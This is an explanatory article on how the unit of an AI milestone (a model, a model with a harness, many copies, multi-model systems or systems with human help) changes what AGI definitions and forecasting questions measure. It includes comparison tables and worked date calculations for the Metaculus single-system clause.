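# What counts as "the AI" when an AI milestone is reached: one model, a model with tools, many copies, or a system that includes people

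## What can "an AI" mean in a milestone?

An AI milestone is a level of capability that researchers, companies and forecasters use to mark progress in artificial intelligence. Human-level general intelligence, or AGI, is the best-known example, and the automation of scientific research is another. People often define the capability carefully but say only that "an AI" must achieve it. The entity that must show the capability is the unit of the milestone, and a milestone without a stated unit can describe several different events.

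The sentence "an AI can do a month-long research project" has at least six readings, which differ in what counts as part of the AI and in who put it there.

| Unit | Inside the boundary | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One trained network, alone | The developer that trained it |
| Model in a harness (an agent) | The network and the software that feeds it text, keeps its notes and carries out its actions | The same developer, another company, or the people running the test |
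| Many instances of one model | Several running copies of one network, and the arrangement that divides the work | One developer for the network, often someone else for the arrangement |
| System of different models | Networks from one or more developers, under one arrangement | Several developers, with one designer over the whole |
| Ecosystem | Many separately built AI systems that exchange work | Nobody, as a whole |
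| Any of these with people helping | All of the above, plus the people whose choices shape the result | The builders and the helpers together |

### Models, harnesses and agents

A model is a trained network with fixed weights, the numerical values that training produces. Most of the models that matter here are large language models, which take in text (often images too) and produce text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is everything the network receives in one call, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and results of earlier work. The output is a sample from a probability distribution, y ~ M(· | c), so the same context c can give a different output y on another try. The call doesn't change the weights, and nothing carries over to the next call unless other software puts it back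 into the context.

Under the first reading, the sentence about the research project is hard to make sense of. Although a bare model can write a research plan, or perhaps a whole paper, in one answer, it cannot run an experiment, wait for the data and change course.

The harness is the software that makes this possible. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word from horse tack to software testing, where a test harness runs code under controlled conditions, and from there to machine learning. The word also still refers to an evaluation harness, which runs standard tasks and records the scores. The programming benchmark SWE-bench uses it this way. The two kinds of harness are easy to confuse, but an evaluation harness measures the agent from outside, while an agent harness is part of what is being tested.

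*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of an agent harness as a loop. The harness first assembles a context from the goal, the history, the stored notes and a description of the available tools. A tool is any outside function the harness can execute on request, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model then returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness checks that request against its permissions and budget, carries it out if it passes, converts the result to text and updates its records. Then it either calls the model again or stops. The records are the agent's memory and consist of summaries, notes and files that persist between calls, some of which go into the next context. The model only proposes actions, and one call to it may lead to several executed actions or to none.

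In the research project, the model's output might be a request to run an experiment. The harness runs it overnight, saves the data and places a short summary in the next context. Contexts have a maximum length, so after some weeks most of the early work no longer fits, and the model can use only the parts of it that the harness stored and can retrieve. Poor note-keeping could make the project fail even if every answer from the model were good.

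An agent is a model running in a harness that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. Two instances of a model have the same weights but separate contexts, so one cannot use a result the other has produced until software passes it along.

### Why tests measure the pair

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) represents a deployed agent as a pair, S = (M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness. Other papers use nearly the same notation. Zhang and colleagues write H[M], *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses (m, h), and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses "Agent = Model + Harness" and defines the harness as all the code and configuration that is not the model.

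Nobody can test M alone, because something has to deliver the question, limit the length of the answer and extract the answer from the text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats a single question to a model as a limiting case of an agent, with one call and no outside action. The score people attribute to a model is therefore the score of a pair (M, H) in which H is minimal. A minimal H may matter little for an exam question, but in a month of research H does a large part of the work, and there is no obvious default for it.

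The harness's contribution can't simply be measured separately and subtracted, because it varies from model to model. Zhang and colleagues tested four general-purpose harnesses with each of four models on six benchmarks, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and with the benchmark. They also compared how often each pairing finished its runs cleanly with the rate predicted from the model's average and the harness's average. The differences changed sign from one benchmark to another. A ranking of models tested with one harness therefore partly reflects which models that harness suits.

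Lehmann and Vahdati conclude that the complete system is the unit of capability measurement. On the public games of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 in a simple harness and 100 in harnesses that engineers had steered. Comparison is still possible if either the model or the harness stays fixed. *MedicalHarness* compares harnesses while keeping the tasks, model version, context window, time limit and random seeds constant. The prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping change because they are part of the harness.

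H and M can have different builders. OpenAI makes the harness Codex CLI and Anthropic makes Claude Code, but OpenCode comes from a company that trains neither firm's models. Testers also write harnesses. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks models, runs some of its tests of office work in its own open-source harness. A headline that credits the result only to the model leaves out whoever built the harness.

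### From one agent to many, and to people

A harness can run several copies of one model or several different models. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* lists launching subagents, handoffs between them and rules that send subtasks to different models as possible parts of a harness. The pair (M, H) can therefore describe a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide or check work under a common arrangement, and the notation doesn't show how many copies ran.

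In the third reading of the sentence, one instance might plan the project, twenty might run experiments and another might check the results, all with the same weights. "Month-long" then becomes ambiguous. It could mean a calendar month, or work that would take one person a month but that the twenty-two instances finish by the evening. In a system of different models, one developer's model may write the analysis while a rival's model catches the errors. If the paper turns out well, neither model has shown that it could have produced it alone. The system still has a designer, though, who chose the parts and can describe the whole.

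An ecosystem has no such designer. One firm's agent might buy a literature search from a second firm's system and a statistical analysis from a third's, without anyone having planned the whole project. Some writers go further and consider the possibility of "patchwork AGI", in which a network of agents has general intelligence that no single agent has. Claims about an ecosystem are difficult to test because nobody can rerun the whole of it under controlled conditions.

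The sixth reading can combine with any of the others. A human in the loop is a person whose choices during the work affect the result. This includes someone who reads ten draft papers and submits the best one, but not someone who watches a screen and never intervenes. Calling an AI "autonomous" is therefore informative only if the speaker specifies which kinds of human input were absent, such as choosing the question, correcting mistakes, or picking among attempts.

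People can also contribute before the run starts, through their work on the harness. Lehmann and Vahdati raise this as a problem for claims of general intelligence. If an engineer must study the failures on each new task and then redesign the tools and control flow, the progress reflects the engineer's growing understanding, transferred into the software by hand. Such a system may run untouched for a month and still depend on a person for every new kind of project. A claim that it was autonomous during the run would be correct, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about more than that run.

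### The moving boundary of "the model"

The model is the smallest unit a claim can name, and it seems the safest because a file of weights is a definite object. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and standards documents, and found definitions of "AI model" to be sparse and often derivative. They propose that a model consists only of the trained parameters and the architecture that specifies how to use them. This includes the weights and any adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights attached to a finished network. A mixture-of-experts network, which sends each piece of input to a few of its many subnetworks, counts as one model because its parts produce a single inference together and are not usable separately. The definition excludes the system prompt (the provider's standing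 instructions), a database for looking up documents and the setting for randomness. It also makes an AI agent a system rather than a model.

The test is principled, but techniques can move from outside the model to inside it. In 2022 researchers found that language models reason better when the prompt asks for intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The request was in the prompt, so it was outside the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this discovery led to a new approach to scaling and to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Developers trained these models to work through intermediate steps without being asked. If a forecaster in 2022 had predicted what "a language model without prompting tricks" could do, that wording would not settle whether a late-2024 model with the trick trained into its weights counts.

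Product names create the opposite difficulty, because a single name can cover more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5 at its August 2025 release as a unified system made up of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI said it planned to combine these abilities in a single model. "GPT-5 solved it" therefore referred to a system at the time, but could later have come to refer to one model.

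Anthropic's current models are a second example. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automatic classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5.5, and certain flagged requests go to an older model, Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 depending on the subject. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In Anthropic's apps, the switch is on by default and a label shows which model answered. Customers who call the models from their own software get a refusal unless they set up the switch themselves. So by default, a model name can refer to one answering model or several, depending on how the user reaches it.

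Published results can include answers from fallback models. When Artificial Analysis reported on September 1, 2026 that Fable 5.1 had the highest score it had yet measured on its general index, fallback models had produced about 4% of the output. Although that share is small, the effect can be very large on particular subjects, as the newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The testing company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, in second place, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures.

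Both figures are accurate, but they measure different systems. The higher one measures a system of two models, and the lower one measures Fable 5 together with its safety classifiers. Neither measures the weights of Fable 5 alone, because flagged questions never reached them.

The titles of developers' documents at least partly reflect the change. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI issued a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the older title for its Gemini 3 Pro document, although the document covers product-level safety filters.

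### The distinction in law

European legislators had to distinguish models from systems because they wanted to give different duties to different companies. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a "general-purpose AI model" as an AI model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many downstream systems. It defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A "general-purpose AI system" is an AI system based on a general-purpose model. A company that integrates a model into a system is a "downstream provider", whether it trained the model itself or gets it from someone else under a contract.

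Under the Act's preamble, a model is an essential component of an AI system. It becomes a system only when something further is added, such as a user interface. The European Commission cites this in its published answers to questions about the Act and says that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system. It says "typically" because the Act does not define agents. Article 3 also has no separate entry for many agents working together, so the Act separates the first row of the table from the others but does not distinguish among the rest.

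Sun and colleagues object that the Act defines a general-purpose AI model without defining an AI model, so it is unclear when a company that modifies someone else's model has made a new one and taken on the duties of its provider. They also describe a criminal case from China in which the line between model and system was important. The two developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, argued that the obscene text it produced came from an inherent capability of the language model they had integrated, which another company had made. A Shanghai court convicted them in September 2025, reasoning that components they controlled had drawn the text out of the model.

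### What depends on the unit

Whether a milestone claim is true can depend on what "the AI" means. Suppose a company announces that its AI has completed a month-long research project, when fifty agents ran in parallel and a scientist decided each Monday which lines of work to drop. The announcement is true of a multi-agent system with a human in the loop. But a reader who takes "its AI" to mean one agent working alone will believe something the company has not tested.

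The meaning of "an AI" also affects whether two forecasters are predicting the same event. If one says 2028 and the other 2033, they may disagree about the pace of progress, or the first may be counting any combination of agents and helpers while the second requires a single agent with no help. The broader condition includes the narrower one, so it cannot be met later, and the probability that it has been met by any given year is at least as high. Two people with the same beliefs about the technology can therefore give dates five years apart, and the average of their dates would not be a forecast of either event.

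## Which unit do the main definitions of AGI and transformative AI name?

Most definitions of AGI name their unit in a word or two, such as "systems", "an AI" or "machines". Definitions of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did, are often just as brief about the unit. Readers can compare the nine definitions below by which noun each uses and whether it allows many copies, outside tools and human help, though the wording often leaves one or more of these open.

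### OpenAI's "systems" and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" can mean that each system must outperform humans at most of this work, or that a collection of systems must do so together, with one writing software and another handling insurance claims. Specialised systems count only under the second reading. The definition doesn't mention copies or tools.

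The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" limits human help without excluding it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* interprets the phrase as the ability to work without a human directing every action, so a person could still set the goal and check the result. A stricter reader might object to the checking, and the Charter gives no threshold for how much human help is allowed.

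OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a more definite test, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 onward. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, a 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Like the Charter, the reported test refers to "systems", but a company earns profit with the help of its sales staff and data centres. A dozen narrow but lucrative products could in principle have met the test.

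Under new terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. The announcement didn't specify whether the panel would examine one model, a product or everything OpenAI had built. Under the latest terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That announcement doesn't mention AGI, and no published term now makes anyone responsible for declaring it. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later supported this reading when he told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, as Android Authority reported.

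People still claim informally that AGI has been reached, and these claims can refer to a different unit from the formal definitions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and added, "I think it might be about this model", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He was referring to one model, whereas OpenAI's Charter refers to systems.

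The difference affects which evidence is relevant. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that a more capable internal model generated the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore not evidence of what Astra can do alone, but under the collective reading of the Charter, the two models' abilities could count together.

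### One system against individual people

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework (Morris et al., 2023) uses the term "AI system". It defines performance as the depth of a system's capabilities compared with human performance on a task, and generality as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Most of the levels are defined by percentile. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system must exceed all humans.

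A percentile compares the system with individuals. Suppose one instance of a model performs at the 50th percentile and a thousand cooperating instances perform at the 99th. The definitions don't specify whether to rate the single instance, which would be Competent, or the group, which would be Virtuoso. One of the framework's principles favours rating the group. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it as Morris and colleagues caring about what a system can do, not how it does it, and dividing work among instances is arguably part of the how.

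Morris and colleagues rate human involvement on a separate autonomy scale, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this scale as independent of the performance level, not a condition of it. A system could therefore reach a high performance level while people use it only as a tool. That doesn't mean their corrections should count towards its score, because a tester who allowed them would be measuring the people as well. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that the autonomy scale describes people's choices about deployment, not the system's capacity to direct itself.

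*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI in the singular, as "an AI that can match or exceed" a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It divides human cognition into ten components, based on a long-established theory from psychology, and gives each 10% of the total score. The tests come from the batteries that psychologists use on people. This is a practical reason for a singular unit, because a test made for one person is hard to give to an entire market of AI services.

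Under this scoring, ten specialised programs, each perfect on one component, would total 100% if another piece of software sent every question to the right one. Whether they would count as AGI depends on whether the package is "an AI". The singular noun doesn't by itself identify a single network, since "A Definition of AGI" scores GPT-5, which was a package of models at its release. Some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus address this ambiguity by requiring a single unified system.

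ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI as "a system's ability to acquire any skill a human can" with human efficiency. On ARC-AGI-3, efficiency means the number of actions a player needs to complete an unfamiliar game, compared with the median for people who completed it. The definition doesn't settle whether to count one copy's actions or the whole group's when copies work together. If fifty instances each explored a game and shared what they learned with a fifty-first, that last instance could finish in very few actions. It would look extremely efficient if only its own actions counted, but adding up all the exploration could make the group much less efficient than a person.

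Although the definition doesn't mention tools, ARC Prize has taken a position on them in its testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats results from a harness with code execution as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in its Standard harness, a minimal interface in which the model decides which notes to keep. So the unit it expects includes a harness, but only a minimal one that is the same for every developer.

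### Machines, one program, or a whole process

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, asks about "high-level machine intelligence". This is reached when "unaided machines" can do every task better and at lower cost than human workers. "Unaided" most naturally means without help from people. Machines may presumably help one another, so a group of different systems could qualify. The definition sets no explicit limit on the number of copies, but because of the cost condition, a thousand instances that together outperform an accountant don't count if running them costs more than the accountant.

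Ajeya Cotra chose a much narrower unit in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to forecast when transformative AI might become affordable to train. Her "transformative model" is one trained program that could drive an economic transition by itself. It could run in as many copies as the economy could use, but a combination of different models would not qualify.

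She chose a single model because her method forecasts from the cost of training, so it needs a specific training run to estimate the cost of. Fifty models from a dozen companies would involve many training runs at different dates, with no obvious rule for adding them up. But a forecast based on one model could miss an earlier route. If several cheaper models could together transform the economy, they could do so before anyone trained a single transformative model. Even an accurate date for that model would then be too late for the transformation, which is the event people care about.

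Holden Karnofsky's 2021 concept of PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement") makes the unit a process. It covers AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up such advancement, and it doesn't require a single general system. One group of models might propose experiments while another designs equipment, somewhat as in Eric Drexler's picture of many specialised AI services. Karnofsky was concerned with how fast science and technology could then advance, which depends on the systems' total output, however they divide the work.

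These reasons conflict. Testers can examine a single model before its release, repeat the test and compare it with the next model, but the result may be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of models work together. A definition based on impact includes every route to the effect, but the clearest evidence may come only after the effect has begun. Someone deciding whether to release a model therefore has good reason to prefer a definition that names a single model, while one based on total effect seems more useful to a government preparing for mass unemployment.

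### How (t,n)-AGI counts people

Most of these definitions compare AI with "humans" or "a human" without giving a team size. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a more explicit scale in 2023. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it does better than most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-hour AGI, for example, must beat experts who have an hour. The extended version, (t,n)-AGI, requires a system to outperform n experts working together for time t, so a t-AGI is a (t,1)-AGI.

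Raising either number makes the condition at least as hard to meet, assuming that a group can leave extra members idle or stop early. A (30 days, 30)-AGI would therefore also be a (30 days, 1)-AGI and a (1 day, 30)-AGI. Neither of the last two implies the other, even though both involve 30 person-days of human work. Thirty people can sort a large pile of documents in a day, but thirty mathematicians probably can't find a proof in a day if it would take one of them a month. So describing a task as "a month of human work" is incomplete without the number of people.

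The number n describes only the human side, and the number of AI instances needs a symbol of its own, say k. Suppose the task is to summarise as many court judgments as possible in a month, at a fixed standard of quality. One expert summarises 400, and n experts, who can work independently, summarise 400n. One AI instance summarises 2,000, and k instances summarise 2,000k. The AI system wins when

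2,000k > 400n, or n < 5k.

One instance therefore beats a group of four experts and ties with a group of five, while ten instances of the same model beat a group of 49. The larger number reflects only a decision to run more copies. Winning at this one task wouldn't make the system a (one month, 49)-AGI, which must win on most cognitive tasks, but it shows why n is hard to interpret without k. For the mathematical proof, k might matter much less, because more instances would mean more attempts, but perhaps none would have the necessary idea.

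Ngo deliberately left aside how many copies run and for how long. He expected the main obstacle to be getting an AI to do a task at all. Once one could, he thought, a tiny share of the world's computing power would usually be enough. This is plausible for the proof but less so for the judgments, where the whole task is to produce a large number of them. Some later milestones for automated AI research, such as the "superhuman coder", do specify the number of copies.

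k could become very large. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From AGI to ASI* that a decade of tenfold annual growth would make effective computing power 10 billion times larger. For every AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than people on Earth. They describe the trend as uncertain, and it may well not last. They also describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. One of their four possible routes to it is a large collective of AI agents, so their "system" can evidently be a collective.

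### A company as the unit

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a definition that uses a technology company as the unit instead of an AI system. His "tech company singularity" is the point at which a technology company could become a world leader in essentially any industry within about a year, if its board and chief executive chose to. A company meets the definition even if they never make that choice.

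Here, the unit includes the company's employees, and the board's decision is part of the definition. In the other definitions, a person who corrects a plan is outside the unit, or at best has an unclear status. The company may use any number of models, its own or other people's, with any tools. It is compared with the leading company in each industry rather than with a skilled worker.

A company could therefore pass without owning an AI that meets any of the other definitions, if its staff could do whatever its models couldn't. A company might also own a model that equals a well-educated adult on every cognitive test but lack the factories, permits or suppliers to lead the car industry within a year.

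A definition can also use an organisation as the standard for measuring an AI. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* describes OpenAI's internal roadmap as rising from "Chatbots" at the first level to "Organizations" at the fifth. The roadmap grades the complexity of the tasks an AI can perform, so the unit that reaches a level is still the AI, whereas for Critch it is the company.

The table shows what each definition allows. "Silent" means that the definition does not address the point, even if its authors made a choice in their tests.

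| Definition | Noun | Many copies? | Outside tools? | Human help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "systems" | Silent | Silent | Some, within "highly autonomous" |
| *Levels of AGI* | "AI system" | Silent | Silent | On a separate scale |
| *A Definition of AGI* | "an AI" | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| ARC Prize | "a system" | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| High-level machine intelligence | "unaided machines" | Silent, but total cost matters | Silent | No |
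| Transformative model | One trained model | Yes, of that model | Silent | Silent |
| PASTA | A process carried out by AI systems | Yes | Silent | Little or none |
| (t,n)-AGI | A system | Open by design | Silent | Silent |
| Tech company singularity | A company | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its own people |

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system from three specialised models and runs thousands of copies of each in one harness, with code tools, web access and robots. The system can do every task that human workers do, better and at lower cost, and nobody intervenes while it works. Each model alone can do only about a third of the tasks.

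This system meets OpenAI's definition on the collective reading, and it is high-level machine intelligence. It is also PASTA, because scientific research is among the tasks. It would reach a high level in the DeepMind framework and qualify as a t-AGI if the three models and their harness count as one system, which seems reasonable because one company designed the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is harder to apply, because people could disagree about whether the combination is "an AI". None of the three models is transformative, since none could drive the transition by itself, but the system has the economic effect that Cotra's definition was meant to capture.

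Now suppose the company replaces the three models with one model that has all their abilities. The system does the same work at the same cost, but it now contains a transformative model, and fewer people would hesitate to call it "an AI".

Suppose instead that the company keeps the three models, but they make serious planning errors that twenty employees correct each morning. The output and total cost are again the same. The machines are no longer unaided, so they don't count as high-level machine intelligence, and whether they are "highly autonomous" is debatable. Because the twenty employees are part of the company, it could still pass Critch's test if it can use this output to lead any industry within a year.

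## Why do some forecasting questions require a single unified system?

Two long-running questions on the forecasting website Metaculus concern the dates of the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" AI system. Each question sets four tests, and a "single unified software system" must be able to pass all four. This requirement, the unified-system clause, is meant to stop a chatbot, a maths program and a game-playing program from jointly settling a question about general AI.

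### The tests and the clause

By late October 2025, about 1,700 people had made forecasts on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and about 1,800 had made forecasts on the general AI question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* repeats the general AI question for people betting play money.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
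|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Reasoning or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% average on a question set covering many subjects |
| Technical skill | The 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics | 90% on interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark |
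| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

In a Turing test, human judges talk to a person and a computer and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the computer. A Winograd schema is a short text in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

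Metaculus explains "unified" with two conditions. First, the system must be integrated enough to report on what it is doing. In *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an earlier version of Metaculus' weakly general question, the system must be able, for example, to "explain its reasoning on an SAT problem", or to describe its progress and identify objects while playing the game. The general AI question replaces these examples with explaining an answer on the knowledge test and reporting progress on the model car. Metaculus adds that this condition isn't really meant as a further test of introspection. Second, the system must be "a single system applicable to many problems", not several "sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above" that a developer has simply "cobbled together".

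Andy Matuschak's published notes include copies of both questions with the same explanation of "unified", although his copy of the weakly general question defines an "AI system" where the earlier version defined "an artificial general intelligence". The knowledge test has changed more. A version on Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average, while Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 15, 2026, requires only the average. A system that averages 92% but scores 70% in one subject would fail the first test and pass the second. Both versions still begin with a "single unified software system".

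The general AI question can resolve in three ways, and whichever comes first decides it. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The earlier version of the weakly general question allows a vote only if people contest whether a system qualifies. Developers who say their product meets the criteria are also saying that it is one system. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a committee could vote in 2029 and settle on a date in 2027.

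On the programming test, the general AI question also requires "top-1" accuracy, so the system gets one answer per problem. This rules out top-k accuracy, in which a model produces k answers and only the best one counts. It is unclear whether a harness may write a hundred programs, test them and submit one, since the wording refers to outputs "from the model" and only one program would leave the harness. The top-1 rule doesn't apply to the Turing test or the model car. For those, a single demonstration is enough and the wording sets no limit on earlier failures, so a robot that built the car once in twenty attempts could meet the written condition.

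### How the clause changes the date

The clause rules out combining the results of different models. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick posted in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four tests for weakly general AI. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. Even if each claim is correct, the tally combines the achievements of three models, so the question would still have been open if a fourth program had then explored all 24 rooms of the game. A later model could perhaps pass the three tests by itself, but someone would have to test that.

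The effect on dates follows from the order in which one takes a minimum and a maximum. Let t(i,j) be the date when system i first passes test j. If separate specialists may share the tests, each test is done when the first system passes it, and the whole list is done when the last test falls:

T(specialists) = max over j of [min over i of t(i,j)].

If one system must pass everything, each system finishes when it passes its own last test, and the date is set by whichever system finishes first:

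T(one system) = min over i of [max over j of t(i,j)].

The single-system date can never be earlier than the specialists date. For any system i and any test j, the earliest date anyone passes j is no later than the date i passes it. The last of these earliest dates is therefore no later than the date i passes its last test. This is true of every system, including the first to pass all the tests, so T(specialists) ≤ T(one system).

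Suppose there are three tests and two systems, A and B. A passes tests 1 and 2 in 2026 and test 3 in 2031, while B passes test 3 in 2027 and tests 1 and 2 in 2030.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2031 |
| System B | 2030 | 2030 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Earliest of the two | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Together, the specialists cover the list in 2027, but no single system does until B passes its last tests in 2030. The single-system requirement delays the answer by three years, even though nobody's beliefs about A or B have changed.

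The delay could also be zero. If A had also passed test 3 in 2027, both dates would be 2027. The clause makes no difference if one system has passed every test by the time the specialists have passed them all between them. This is likely when the same models lead on every test, and less likely when the best game-playing system can't hold a conversation. New specialists can bring forward only the date when every test has been passed by some system, because a program that will never pass the Turing test cannot be the single system, even if it masters Montezuma's Revenge early.

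One very hard test can also make the clause irrelevant, if the first system to pass it can already pass the others. People have disagreed about which test is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from May 2023, picked the Turing test from the four for weakly general AI because it is the only one with an adversary. Nearly three years later, Mollick's tally listed the Turing test as passed, but not the Atari game. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader bet against, citing both Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. If the game is the last test to be passed, the important question is whether the program that passes it can also pass the Turing test.

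The formula assumes that a system keeps the abilities it gains. If the update that enabled A to pass test 3 in 2031 also made it fail test 1, A would have passed every test at some time, but no version of A could have passed them all. Because developers keep replacing the models behind a product name, it is safer to treat each version as a separate system. The single-system date is then the date of the first version that can pass every test, which may be later than the date by which the product has passed each test once.

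The comparison also holds only for a fixed list of tests, because a question with the clause can have an earlier expected date than one without it if its tests are easier. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked when the "first unified AI system" would meet four criteria, which combined tests from the two Metaculus questions. The median date among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as a scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour or cause a comparably profound transformation. That definition would allow any number of separate systems, but replacing all human labour is far more demanding than passing four tests. The two groups of respondents were different sizes (at most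 34 and 78), so the comparison isn't precise, but the difference is too large for the single-system requirement to be the main influence on the dates.

### Is a router a unified system?

A programmer in 2027 could write a short program, C, that routes tests 1 and 2 to A and test 3 to B. C would be a new row in the table, with the dates 2026, 2026 and 2027, and it would pass all three tests as soon as it existed. If C counts as one system, the single-system date falls from 2030 to 2027 and the delay disappears. A router like C can match the bottom row of any such table, so the clause has an effect only if "unified" excludes at least some routers.

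Suppose A is a language model and B can only play games. While C is playing, B chooses the moves but can't describe them, so C fails the reporting condition. The programmer can easily fix this by adding a model that watches the screen and reports what happens, for example, that the character has picked up a key and is climbing a ladder. The commentary might be accurate but unconnected to why B moved as it did. Since Metaculus doesn't intend to test introspection, the commentary may well be enough.

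C does much worse on the construction condition because it consists of sub-systems that specialise in the tests, and adding a commentator doesn't change that. If someone gave C a fourth kind of problem, it would have no sub-system to handle it. But having a router doesn't by itself make a system fail the condition. GPT-5 had a router at its release, and the models it chose between differed mainly in speed and depth of reasoning. Each could attempt most kinds of question, so it would be odd to describe GPT-5 as a set of specialised sub-systems.

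A language model that calls tools is harder to judge. If the model uses a calculator on the SAT, it still has to read the problem from an image, decide what to calculate and interpret the result, and it can explain the answer. Few people would say that the calculator made it a collection of specialists. Suppose instead that the model starts a program that engineers built to play Montezuma's Revenge, and then reads the program's log. The model could still report its progress, but the specialist program would be doing the whole test. The calculator and the game program are both tools, and the clause sets no limit on how much of a test a tool may do.

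The conditions on individual tests exclude some of these arrangements even without the clause. A system playing Montezuma's Revenge must learn from what is on the screen, using the standard controls and staying within the limit on playing time. A specialist that had already practised the game for thousands of hours would fail, as would one that read object positions directly from the console's memory. For the SAT, the training data must contain fewer than ten past exams. A tool trained on fifty should presumably disqualify the whole system, since the limit would otherwise have little effect.

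To assemble the model car, a developer might combine a language model with a separate robot model. The language model would take in the instructions and camera images and output a command such as "fit the left front wheel", which the robot model would turn into movements. The actuators are not part of the unit because, under the question's terms, the system already has suitable hardware. The robot model is part of the "software system" because it is software, and the clause doesn't require that system to be a single network.

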